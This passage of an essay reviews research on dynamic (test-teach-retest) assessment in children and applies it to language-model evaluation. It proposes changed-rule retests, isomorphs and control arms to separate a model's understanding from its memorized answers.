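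In a study from Leiden University in the Netherlands, *Dynamic testing and cognitive flexibility* (2018), Stad and three colleagues tested whether counting the hints children need improves predictions of school achievement over an unaided pretest alone. They recruited 205 children aged six and seven, who completed series of puppets whose sex, colours and patterns changed by rule. Between the pretest and retest, some children had two training sessions with graduated prompts, while the others did dot-to-dot puzzles. Teachers supplied the children's score bands on the national mathematics test.

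Children who needed fewer hints tended to do better in mathematics. After accounting for the pretest score, each extra hint was associated with 23% lower odds of being in the top quarter nationally rather than the bottom quarter, so a child who needed five more hints than a classmate would have about a quarter of the classmate's odds. Once the analysis included both the hint count and whether the child had clearly improved, the pretest score was no longer a significant predictor. This is evidence against Embretson's explanation, but it isn't decisive, because 12 puzzles measure initial ability with a fair amount of error, and the hint count may be supplying information about initial ability that the pretest missed.

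Stad's classification of children as "learners" was less convincing. A child counted as a learner if the retest score was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the pretest score. Among trained children, 45 of the 72 learners were in the top two mathematics bands, compared with 20 of the 43 nonlearners. But 20 of the 76 untrained children also counted as learners, so a child can evidently qualify through practice and luck.

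Stad also gave the children a card-sorting test in which the sorting rule changed partway through. This shorter test predicted mathematics scores about as well as the hint count did, and the two together predicted them better than either alone, which suggests that hint counts do not measure only flexible thinking. The card-sorting test is itself partly dynamic, since the examiner told the child whether each sort was right. Stad does not state when the children took the mathematics test, so both measures may be related to mathematics ability at the time of testing without predicting later achievement.

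Other evidence on hints is less favourable. Gruhn and colleagues gave 275 Dutch children a computerised reading test with one hint after each wrong answer. Dixon and colleagues report that first-attempt scores predicted growth in reading comprehension, but second-attempt scores, after the hint, did not. They suggest that one hint was too few and the follow-up too short. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if first-attempt scores held nearly all the useful information.

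Reviews from 2025 largely agree with earlier research. Wiersema's (2025) master's thesis, *The Application of Dynamic Assessment for Performance Prediction in Education*, covers 26 studies and concludes that dynamic assessment predicts school performance and works best as a supplement to static tests. A supplementary role seems right, given increments of around 5%.

### A language disorder or too little exposure?

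The most convincing use of dynamic assessment is to interpret an ordinary test score that is ambiguous. Wood and colleagues describe a kindergarten child who speaks Tamil at home and starts learning English at school. The child does badly on a test of English letter sounds. The same low score could be because the child has had little exposure to English letters or because the child has trouble learning how letters and sounds go together.

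Speech therapists face the same problem with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty with language that affects about 7.6% of children. In a bilingual child, the disorder shows up in both languages. According to *One Call Away* (2025), a review of remote assessment for bilingual children, therapists often misdiagnose these children, either by mistaking unfamiliarity with a language for a disorder or by attributing a real disorder to unfamiliarity.

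A dynamic test tries to distinguish a language disorder from limited exposure to the language by teaching the child something new during the session. In *A new dynamic word learning task to diagnose language disorder*, Matrat, Delage and Kehoe (2023) taught new words through shared storybook reading to 60 French-speaking children aged four to eight, 17 of whom had a language disorder. Scores on a vocabulary test depend on how often a child has heard the words at home and at school. A word-learning task gives every child the same few chances to learn the words, so differences in past exposure should matter less.

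Orellana, Wada and Gillam (2019), in *The use of dynamic assessment for the diagnosis of language disorders*, reviewed seven studies of bilingual children aged three to eight. The tests covered naming, word endings, made-up words and storytelling. Sensitivity, the share of children with a language disorder whom the test flags, ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. Specificity, the share of children without one whom the test clears, ranged from 0.80 to 0.96.

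The positive likelihood ratio combines the two:

LR+ = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The positive likelihood ratio is how many times more often a test flags a child who has the disorder than a child who doesn't. Orellana and colleagues put it at 7.34 for dynamic assessment. Dollaghan and Horner (2011), in *Bilingual Language Assessment*, found 4.12 for language measures in general, used with Spanish-English bilingual children. The two reviews cover different studies, so the difference between these ratios only roughly indicates how much dynamic assessment adds.

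A child from the general population has a 7.6% chance of having the disorder, which is odds of 0.076/0.924, or about 0.08. A positive result on the dynamic test multiplies those odds by 7.34, giving odds of 0.60, or a probability of 38%. With a ratio of 4.12, the probability would be 25%. Most children flagged in a general screening would therefore not have the disorder, even with the better test. If a teacher's concerns have already raised the chance to 30%, the same result on the dynamic test raises it to 76%.

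This accuracy does not clearly come from gain scores, which is a problem for test-teach-retest. Orellana and colleagues found that bilingual children with a disorder scored lower than other bilingual children both before and after teaching, but the evidence on gain scores was inconclusive. The examiner's rating of how readily the child learned did better, separating the groups in three of the five studies that examined it, although the abstract describes its success as consistent. A rating can reflect how hard the examiner had to work and whether the child began to use a strategy unprompted, which two test scores leave out. It can also reflect the examiner's expectations, especially if the examiner has guessed which children have a diagnosis.

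Orellana and colleagues warn that weak methods in the seven studies may have inflated the accuracy figures. Nobody has a fully reliable way to diagnose language disorder in bilingual children, so researchers compared the dynamic tests with an uncertain standard. Seven studies is also little evidence for a method that clinicians widely recommend.

A companion review by Dixon's team, *Does dynamic assessment offer an alternative approach*, found some evidence that dynamic tests predict reading disorder better than static ones in bilingual students. In one of the studies it covers, Petersen and colleagues tested children at the start of kindergarten and followed them to the end of first grade. Among 300 Hispanic pupils, most of them still learning English, a static reading test identified about a third of those who later had reading difficulties. Dynamic measures identified at least 87%, but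 they also flagged more than 20% of the pupils who turned out to read normally (a specificity below 0.80).

Testing bilingual children is the closest human parallel to testing a language model, because in both cases a single score mixes ability with prior exposure. The child may have had too little exposure to the tested material, and the model too much. In principle, testers can solve both problems by teaching something that none of the test-takers has met and then checking who can use it.

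Evidence on whether unfamiliar material improves a test is mixed. Wood and colleagues found that dynamic tests with made-up words correlated more strongly with reading than tests with real words. They think this is because children can recognise real words by sight but have to work out made-up ones. However, tests with invented symbols did no better than tests with ordinary letters.

The parallel is also limited because a language disorder is a difficulty with learning language, while memorization is not a difficulty with learning at all. A child with the disorder should respond poorly to a language lesson, but a pupil like Ben, who has memorized last year's answers, may learn this year's method quickly once someone teaches it. A good response to teaching is therefore evidence against a disorder, but it doesn't show how the pupil got the earlier answers right.

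### Unfulfilled potential

Feuerstein's free form of teaching drew the earliest sustained criticism. In *Feuerstein's Dynamic Assessment Approach* (1992), Craig Frisby and Jeffery Braden objected to it on semantic, logical and empirical grounds, and the Israeli psychologist David Tzuriel published a reply the same year. Some of these complaints were still current in 2018, when Elliott, Resing and Beckmann noted in *Dynamic assessment: a case of unfulfilled potential?* that critics find Feuerstein's concepts unclear and teachers find his language hard to follow. They added that his theory had changed little in three decades while psychology had moved on. They also credited him with great influence on how psychologists think about children's potential, though that influence does not show that his test is valid.

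One defence of dynamic assessment is that it was meant to help children learn, not to predict how well they would do. H. Carl Haywood, quoted by Elliott and colleagues, said he could not understand "what makes psychologists want to be fortune tellers". Many tests can predict that a child will fail, but Haywood wanted tests that would help a teacher prove the prediction wrong. If an examiner finds out what help a child needs and the school provides it, a prediction of failure should turn out to be wrong.

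Elliott and colleagues illustrate why dynamic tests are hard to validate with the example of Olivia, a struggling pupil whose dynamic test suggests a lot of untapped potential. If her school carries on as before, that potential will probably stay untapped, and the test will seem to have been wrong. How well a dynamic test predicts learning therefore depends partly on the teaching that follows. This is a reasonable explanation for some weak correlations, but if it were used to explain every failed prediction, the test would be impossible to refute. Stad suggests checking whether dynamic scores predict pupils' progress under adaptive, individual teaching better than they predict scores on an ordinary school test.

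There is even less evidence that dynamic assessment helps guide teaching. In 2003 Elliott called for controlled studies comparing teaching plans based on dynamic assessment with plans based on static tests. Elliott and colleagues write that no such study had appeared by 2018. They also doubt Feuerstein's idea that an examiner can identify and repair a faulty mental process. Kearns and Fuchs reviewed 50 studies and found few in which training such processes helped struggling pupils academically. Xiang, Espin and Veerbeek (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Use of Dynamic Testing*, have since collected 58 studies from 2011 to 2024 and are looking for evidence that using the test results improves pupils' performance. Their preliminary report describes wide differences in how researchers run the tests and in what the tests are meant to measure.

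Jens Beckmann, one of Elliott's co-authors, sees those differences as the underlying problem. Researchers use "learning ability", "cognitive modifiability" and "learning potential" almost interchangeably, although a test of one would need different evidence from a test of another. He therefore argues that researchers can't validate dynamic assessment in general and must validate each test separately, starting with a clear statement of what it measures, in whom and for what purpose. He also proposes that a dynamic test used for diagnosis should identify more of the children who have a difficulty than an ordinary test does, without wrongly flagging more of those who don't.

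This objection affects the averages in the meta-analyses too. In the 2022 analysis by Wood and colleagues, the overall correlation between dynamic and static tests of the same skill averaged 0.60, but it was 0.73 for sound awareness and only 0.34 for symbol-sound learning. The higher correlation suggests that the two kinds of test measure much the same thing, while the lower one could mean either that the dynamic test measures a separate ability to learn or only that one of the tests is unreliable.

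The reply to Beckmann is that a school can use a test without a settled theory of what it measures. If a few minutes of teaching and testing help identify five-year-olds who will struggle to read, the school has reason to use the test. This reply is fair for a reading screen, because a later reading test will show whether the prediction was right. It is much less satisfactory when the aim is to find out how a test-taker reached an answer, because that requires knowing what the test measures.

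### No validation against memorized answers

None of the reviews described here reports a study that tested whether dynamic assessment can distinguish children who understand a method from children who have memorized answers. Researchers could easily test this directly by giving some children the answers in advance, teaching others the method, and asking examiners who don't know which children are in which group to sort them by their response to hints. The published studies instead compare dynamic scores with later achievement, with a diagnosis, or with scores before the help. Examiners had little reason to test for memorization, since they could usually prevent it by using invented words and unfamiliar puzzles.

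Good predictions can't replace that missing evidence, because memorizing is useful at school. In one test that Dixon and colleagues reviewed, 137 Danish children had to learn the names of three cartoon animals, "sput", "laf" and "ky", over as many as 42 trials with corrections. Although there was no rule to understand, the share of names the children got right accounted for an extra 6% of the variation in how well they read made-up words five years later, after the researchers had allowed for earlier reading skills. That is slightly more than the median for all the dynamic tests in the review.

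Swanson and Howard's maintenance score raises the same doubt, because the examiners obtained it by repeating items the children had already heard. A child who remembered the address from a few minutes earlier would have done well. This matters little in a test of memory, but an evaluator who repeated the taught problems to a language model would be measuring memorization, which the retest was supposed to rule out.

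## What results would separate understanding from memorization?

Retesting a model on new problems stops it from simply repeating the answers it was taught, but the gain score still doesn't measure understanding. Although a gain shows that the model can learn from its prompt, it doesn't by itself show why the model answered other questions correctly before the lesson. An evaluator who treated large gains as evidence of understanding would rank Ben, who hasn't learned the method yet, above Ana, who already knows it.

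The evaluator therefore needs a measurement on which different ways of reaching the earlier answers lead to different results.

### Predictions for three idealized models

Three hypothetical models answer the shop question correctly, each using a different pupil's method. Ben's model looks up stored answers, Chloe's relies on surface patterns, and Ana's applies the general rule. All three can learn from a lesson, but Ben's and Chloe's models go back to their old methods whenever a question looks familiar.

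| Measurement | Stored answers (Ben) | Surface patterns (Chloe) | General rule (Ana) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | Right | Right | Right |
| Isomorph, before teaching | Wrong | Right if the pattern holds, otherwise wrong | Right |
| Hints needed on the isomorph | Few or many, depending on how fast it learns | None if the pattern holds, otherwise few or many | None |
| Transfer after teaching | Good if it learned the lesson | Good if it learned the lesson, patchy if it learned a new pattern | Good, as before the lesson |
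| Original question after the rule changes | Old answer, now wrong | Old answer, now wrong | Right under the new rule |

A benchmark score comes from the original questions, where all three models look the same. The isomorph catches Ben's model but may miss Chloe's. For example, the answer to the problem about the town of 2,000 people is 1,980, so a model that always picks the option just below the starting number gets it right. To catch Chloe's model, the evaluator has to guess its shortcut and write an isomorph on which the shortcut fails, such as one with a 25% rise followed by a 20% cut.

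*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes tests in which models played isomorphs of tic-tac-toe, which reworded the rules but left the game itself unchanged. A model relying on memorized positions should have played worse. Play stayed about the same, even in versions that the models seldom recognized as tic-tac-toe, so memorized positions can't be the whole explanation.

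Chloe's kind of success is harder to detect. According to *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), models can tell when a technical term appears in the wrong context. They are unreliable at spotting a wrong definition when the context is right, and they sometimes reject correct definitions. A model would behave this way if it knew which words go together but only loosely understood how the concepts relate.

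Hint counts add limited evidence. A count of zero only repeats the isomorph result. Any other count reflects how fast the model learns, and Ben's model could be a fast learner. Transfer after teaching has the same weakness, since all three models can do well after learning the lesson. Poor transfer is evidence about the lesson and what the model learned from it, but not about the original answers.

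### Changing the rule

Of the five measurements, the changed-rule retest most clearly separates understanding from memorization. The evaluator changes the rule and asks the original question again, so a model that memorized the answer can still repeat it, but it is now wrong. On the other four measurements, a stored answer is either right or doesn't help. If the prompt explains that the shop calculates every change on the original price, Ana's model answers $80, while Ben's and Chloe's models still answer $75.

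Even so, an answer of $75 is ambiguous because the ordinary method also gives $75. A model that understands percentages but ignores the new rule, perhaps taking it for a mistake, would give the same answer as Ben's. The evaluator can tell the two models apart by keeping the new rule and changing the numbers. Suppose the shop raises a $60 price by 50% and then cuts it by 20%. The new rule gives 60 + 30 − 12, or $78, and the ordinary method gives 90 × 0.8, or $72. Chloe's shortcut leads to an answer just under $60, and Ben's model has no stored answer. A model that answers $78 here but $75 on the original question can use the new rule but falls back on the old answer when the question is familiar. A model that answers $72 can calculate but has not adopted the new rule.

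Giving the old answer is stronger evidence of memorization than giving the new one is of understanding, because a model may well have memorized the original answer and still follow a clear new instruction. Suppose, with invented figures, that models relying on a stored answer give the old answer 60% of the time, and that models using the general rule give it 5% of the time. A model with a stored answer is then 12 times as likely as one using the rule to give the old answer (0.60/0.05), while a model using the rule is only about 2.4 times as likely as one with a stored answer to give the correct new answer (0.95/0.40).

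Models do revert in practice. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) found that models often returned to standard arithmetic when the examples in the prompt followed altered rules. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports that when problems were rewritten to ask for a different quantity, models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem. In one case the model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then made up a calculation that led to 20, the original answer. Such errors were more common on older benchmarks, which are more likely to appear in training data.

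The clearest link between reverting and memorization comes from riddles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles from the internet to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered every item ten times, getting 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, they had looked for a trick.

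Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (odds ratio 0.76). A general bias toward trick answers would not explain why models failed more often on altered versions of the riddles they had memorized.

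These rates probably overstate the problem for models that reason at length before answering, because Fascendini and colleagues collected all responses without extended reasoning. The models also differed a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick on most of the altered riddles, while each of the others kept looking for one on more than a third of trials.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same kind of failure with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 variants with changed answers. The best of the 11 models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often repeating the well-known solution even though it no longer fitted.

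Reverting doesn't always mean that the model stored that answer. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes tests on puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, in which solvers work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few translated sentences. When the sentences were changed, models sometimes gave answers that contradicted the new versions. The models could have memorized these answers from the published solutions, or they could have applied habits learned from widely used languages. Testing the same models on newly written puzzles in extinct languages would help separate the two explanations.

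### Explaining a concept without being able to use it

The changed-rule retest compares a model's answers before and after a change. Another approach compares what a model can explain with what it can do. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that tests made for people assume human misunderstandings are few and predictable, so a short exam can rule them all out. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

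Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f\* is the correct one. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if passing it guarantees understanding for anyone in F_h:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

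A language model's interpretation of a concept may come from a different set, F_l. If some interpretations in F_l match f\* on every question in S but differ from it elsewhere, a model can pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great. It can occur without contamination, so even an exam that no model has seen could be a bad test of models.

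To look for such cases, they used definitions as the keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models were DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2-VL, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples of it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

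The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rate was 40% for producing examples and 40% for editing them. For classification, the reported failure rate was 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing. A guess is right half the time, so about 28% of the classifications were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rate for producing examples (23%), and Qwen2-VL had the highest (62%).

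A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Both objections are fair. Ben, for example, could recite the definition of a percentage. Mancoridis and colleagues found that adding several correctly classified examples to the keystone improved performance on further examples only modestly. They also judged that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but measuring human performance would have been more convincing. The critique also halves all three failure rates to undo the rescaling, which goes too far because Mancoridis and colleagues rescaled only the classification rate.

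A second procedure needed no human graders. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its own answers in a separate conversation. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then disagreed with that answer when grading it. Across nine models, the grades were wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the bound is less secure because a badly worded question could also produce a disagreement.

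There seems to be no direct replication on newer models, but a related experiment suggests that the gap has narrowed without closing. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tested 15 models on 400 scenarios about human rights in daily life. Every model scored higher on understanding the situation than on reasoning about what it allowed people to do. The average drop was 24%, but it was only 5% for GPT-6.1-sol, the strongest model tested, and 28 to 37% for the four weakest.

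Models sometimes fail to apply a concept because they make mistakes carrying out a procedure. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes models that explained perfectly how to compare decimals but could not reliably say whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the knowing-doing gap and notes that it disappears when the model writes its method as a program and a computer runs it. If the program gives the right answer, the model knew the method but made a mistake carrying it out. A test that records only whether each answer is wrong can't be used to distinguish this fault from Ben's.

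### Do people and models fail in the same ways?

Mancoridis and colleagues assume that a person who can state a rule can apply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Lupyan had earlier found that people who can correctly explain how to tell odd numbers from even ones still sometimes call 798 odd. This looks a lot like potemkin understanding in people.

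Studdiford and Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios to complete. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The answer is colder. People and models often get this wrong, but both do well when the soup is on the stove. People were right only 71% of the time overall. In a second group, people who were given the same scenario again tended to repeat their mistakes, and some defended them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors well.

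The types of scenario that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model Gemma 4 12B (a correlation of 0.89). To see why, Studdiford and Lupyan looked inside models and found some neurons that respond to a scenario's specific content, such as whether it mentions Chicago or a painting, and others that respond to its abstract structure. When they disturbed the neurons, they found that the content-sensitive ones were mainly responsible for the models' resemblance to people. They conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

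The experiment shows this more directly for models than for people, because it disturbed neurons only in the models. People and models could make the same errors for different reasons. Two of the best models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, also made errors that were less like people's. They got 90% and 87% right, well above the human average. Studdiford and Lupyan also acknowledge that inconsistent answers don't prove that someone lacks an abstract rule, since they may have the rule and fail to use it.

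The riddle study suggests the opposite. Fascendini and colleagues gave the same items to 100 adults, who got 50.5% of the genuine riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right, whereas the models did better on the genuine ones. The difference between people and models is harder to dismiss on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones. The comparison on genuine riddles is somewhat unfair, because the researchers dropped answers from people who already knew a riddle but kept those from models that had memorized it.

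The two findings are compatible if the models had memorized answers to the riddles but not to the question about Ali's soup. The answer to a famous riddle may have appeared hundreds of times in a model's training data. Nobody has published a standard answer about Ali's soup, so models and people both have to rely on general expectations about stoves. People would then be a reasonable guide to how models fail on unfamiliar everyday material, but a poor one where a model has memorized the answers.

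### Evidence that models can follow an unfamiliar rule

If models can only match surface patterns, they should fail when a rule requires text unlike anything in their training data. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented languages. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine word patterns without grasping meaning. The researchers described each language in ordinary English and gave no examples of the desired output.

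One experiment included something close to a placebo hint. It used three prompts, each asking for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for ordinary English. The second, the placebo, did too, but also listed some letter pairs that are rare in English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models merely echoed their prompts, the second and third would have had similar effects. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up none of the letter pairs with the first prompt, 0.2% with the second and 57% with the third. The open model OLMo and a version of Qwen that reasons before answering showed the same pattern. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, used slightly more rare pairs when asked to write in the language, but not reliably more than when it had only seen the list.

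Writing with a given list of letter pairs is fairly simple. A harder task was translating sentences into a language, with correct answers that shared no characters with the prompt. Some models produced exact matches, although most attempts fell short. The researchers also searched several large training collections for parts of the tasks and found nothing relevant. They describe the results as proof of some abstraction in these models, but not as evidence of human-like understanding. A model could not produce those translations with Chloe's shortcuts alone, so the strong claim that models are only parrots looks wrong.

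*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) uses cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. People in a hurry are more likely to go by the purpose. A model copying published results on human judgement might do the same when its prompt mentions a time limit, even though the limit puts no pressure on it. Most of the models didn't change their judgements significantly. On newly written cases, people and models both moved slightly away from the rule's wording. The researchers take both results as signs that the models have the concept of a rule.

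### Why no set of answers proves a rule

There is also a philosophical objection to the whole project. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take it from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. All your past sums fit addition, but they also fit another operation, which Kripke called "quus":

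x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Your past answers don't show that you meant addition by "plus", so they don't make 125 rather than 5 the right answer to 68 plus 57. They also fit quus, a rule that matches addition for smaller numbers but gives 5 here. One more correct sum would rule out this version of quus, but not a version that changes at 1,000. The answers to any finite test, with or without teaching, fit infinitely many other rules.

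If someone replies that the model has a disposition to add, which would show in any sum, the sceptic can ask how anyone knows that the disposition is to add and not to "quadd". Kripke answered that a community corrects its members, and a use of a word is right if it survives that correction. Barman and colleagues point out that a model taking a benchmark isn't corrected in this way, and its answers are only compared with a fixed list of past judgements. A dynamic assessment restores some correction, since the examiner responds to mistakes. But correction settles only which answer counts as right, not what in the model produces the answer.

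The argument applies to people as much as to models, so it gives no reason to credit Ana with a rule and deny one to a model that answers as she does. Each question can rule out only some of the rival explanations for those answers. An evaluator should focus on alternatives the model could plausibly have picked up, such as a stored answer, a shortcut or a rule that fails on large numbers, and choose questions on which these give different answers. The evaluator can ignore a version of quus that nothing in training would favour.

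Barman and colleagues' experiments show that high scores on ordinary problems can hide weaknesses. They used 214 primary-school word problems, each with a partner that had the same structure but a new setting and numbers. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved 91.6% and 90.2% of the partner problems directly. When they had to write a general formula from the first problem and apply it to the partner, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. With much larger numbers, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 43.5%.

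A model's score can fall even if the model has the rule. In another test, models received a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and had to apply it repeatedly. Qwen3-32B got 90% of the sums right with 5-digit numbers and 39% with 35-digit numbers. Slips at a constant rate per digit would have produced a score of about 48% on the longer sums (0.90⁷, because they have seven times as many digits), so occasional slips could account for most of the fall. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to zero, where the same calculation predicts about 25%, so something else must have gone wrong. Correct answers need checking too, because Qwen3-32B applied the given rule correctly in only 24 of its 90 correct 5-digit sums.

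### Understanding as degree and range

It makes more sense to ask how much a model can do with a rule, and over what range of cases, than whether it understands, because these results are hard to fit into a yes-or-no answer.

Reid and Vempala (2024), in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, propose a five-level scale for how much a person or model can do with an algorithm. The first level is getting the right answer on simple inputs, the second is showing the steps, and the third is writing instructions that work for any input. Reid and Vempala note that a fixed computer program could pass all three. The fourth level is explaining why the algorithm works or finding an example with a given property, and the fifth is reasoning about what would happen if the algorithm or its input changed. The changed-rule retest belongs near the top of this scale, although it requires only the new result, not an explanation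 of the difference. Reid and Vempala present the levels as increasingly abstract but don't claim that passing one guarantees passing those below it. The potemkin results are a reason for that caution, since the models could explain concepts they failed to use.

A model can score high on a retest even if it can learn new rules only within a limited range. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) describes a neural network trained to learn new rules from examples. It could learn a rule that repeats a word any number of times from two to eight, but not nine, because no rule in its training had produced an output longer than eight words. The network would have appeared perfectly flexible on a changed-rule retest that used only two to eight repetitions.

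*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found a more gradual limit. Models chose worse moves, and made more illegal ones, as positions became less like those in ordinary games. The illegal moves are better evidence of this limit, because a strange position makes it harder to find a good move but does not change how a bishop moves. Such a model applies the rules less reliably in unfamiliar positions, so a single score for "understanding chess" would depend mostly on which positions the evaluator chose.

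## How is the procedure run and scored on a language model?

If a model's score depends on which problems the evaluator chooses, the evaluator should choose them before teaching starts and not change them afterward. The procedure is otherwise much like the one used with people, but the evaluator can restart the model, which allows better controls.

### What changes when the learner is a model

An evaluator can run the same model in several parallel conversations, or arms. The model gets the lesson in one arm, a placebo hint in another and nothing in a third. It starts out the same in every arm, so any difference in scores comes from what it received or from chance. Touw and colleagues needed a second group of children as a control because an examiner can teach a child a rule for the first time only once.

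Models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator can give a model the same problem 20 times, restarting it each time so that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, whereas a child would remember them. These runs let the evaluator estimate how often the model solves that problem, for example 65% of the time. Repeated runs remove much of the chance error that makes children's gain scores unreliable, but they don't make up for having too few problems, because they provide evidence about only the problems tested.

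The drawback of teaching a model in its prompt is that the lesson lasts only as long as the conversation, so the model can't be retested a month later to see what it remembers, as a child can. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, list this among the important differences between in-context learning and human learning.

The roadmap, which a group at Stanford published in April 2026, places this kind of testing in a wider theory of measurement. Truong and colleagues distinguish static measurement, which treats ability as a fixed number θ, from dynamic measurement, which follows ability as it changes. They also separate change within a test session from change between sessions. For change within a session they write:

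θ_next = L(θ_now, z, y)

Here z is the difficulty of the latest problem, y is whether the learner got it right, and L is whatever rule turns that experience into a new level of ability. In-context learning changes ability within a session, and further training changes it between sessions. When both happen, the answers alone may not show how much each contributed. As one remedy, Truong and colleagues suggest mixing in problems on which the learner gets no feedback.

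Test-teach-retest on a model with fixed weights avoids most of this difficulty, because nothing changes between sessions and neither the pretest nor the retest includes feedback. But Truong and colleagues note that a before-and-after design measures only the net change. To find out whether the second example or the eighth made the difference, an evaluator has to test the model partway through the lesson. The evaluator can run this extra test in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy, so the test doesn't become part of the lesson, as it would with a child.

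In their roadmap, Truong and colleagues list how to score hints as an open problem, because most existing models of learning assume that feedback only marks an answer right or wrong, and a hint may change ability less than a full explanation does. They also warn that in-context learning may level off more sharply than human learning, so methods from psychology need to be checked on language models before anyone relies on them.

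### A protocol that another team could run

1. Write families of problems. Each family needs a problem to teach with, several isomorphs, some near and far transfer problems, and a version in which the rule changes. Have people check the answers. Truong and colleagues report that about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems, are faulty, and that removing them moved one model from ninth place to second among eleven.
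2. Divide the isomorphs at random between pretest and retest, so that neither set is harder by design.
3. Give the pretest. Put each problem in a new conversation, with no examples or feedback, and collect perhaps 20 answers to each. Give the published benchmark questions in the same way.
4. Choose families that the model often fails, since it has little to gain on the others.
5. Teach the model by explanation, worked examples or feedback on its own attempts. Save the exact text.
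6. Give the retest. Add each new problem to its own copy of the lesson conversation, so that earlier retest problems don't serve as practice.
7. Run the control arms on the same problems, with the same number of turns, the same settings and the same limit on the length of answers.
8. Compare the arms problem by problem, using a scoring rule written down before the first run.

The fourth step introduces regression to the mean, which a control arm on the same problems measures. The evaluator should also record the model's version and turn off any memory feature, since companies update their online models and a restart works only if the model is unchanged.

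The teaching method affects what the retest measures. After an explanation, the model has to apply a rule it has been told, whereas after worked examples it has to find the rule first. Feedback on the model's own attempts addresses its actual mistakes, but two models then get different lessons, which makes their scores harder to compare. This is the old objection to Feuerstein's free teaching.

*TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure, but to grade the teachers. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the questions came from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The teacher was another model, which received the topics behind each question but not the question itself. The two talked for up to 30 turns, and the student then answered each question 64 times with the conversation still in its prompt. Each teacher taught three separate sessions.

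On 166 mathematics questions, the student model scored 60.5% without teaching and between 66.5% and 68.2% after it, depending on the teacher. Giving the student only a list of the topics raised the score to 64.9%, so naming the topics may account for more than half of even the best teacher's gain. When the student model taught a copy of itself, the score reached 66.5%. Teacher and student had the same knowledge, so the lesson can hardly have added any. Li and colleagues conclude that teaching mainly helped the student use ability it already had.

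Worked examples made the lessons less effective. GPT-5's lessons raised the score by 7.1 points without examples and by 4.1 with them, and the gain from Claude 4 Opus's lessons fell from 7.1 points to 2.7. Both gains with examples were smaller than the 4.4-point gain from the list alone. Li and colleagues read the conversations and found that teachers with examples spent their time correcting the student's mistakes on those examples and neglected the general method.

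In chemistry, the student model's score fell from 72.2% unaided to 66.5% after GPT-5's lessons. The topic list alone had already lowered it to 67.0%, so an evaluator who saw only the first two figures would blame the lessons for a drop that mostly occurred without them. The instructions that came with the list also told the model to act as a student learning new material, which may have lowered its score.

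In TeachBench, Li and colleagues departed from the protocol by using the same questions before and after teaching. The teachers couldn't leak the answers, but the student may have seen some of the questions in training. A lesson that named the right topic could then have helped it recall an answer.

### Control arms

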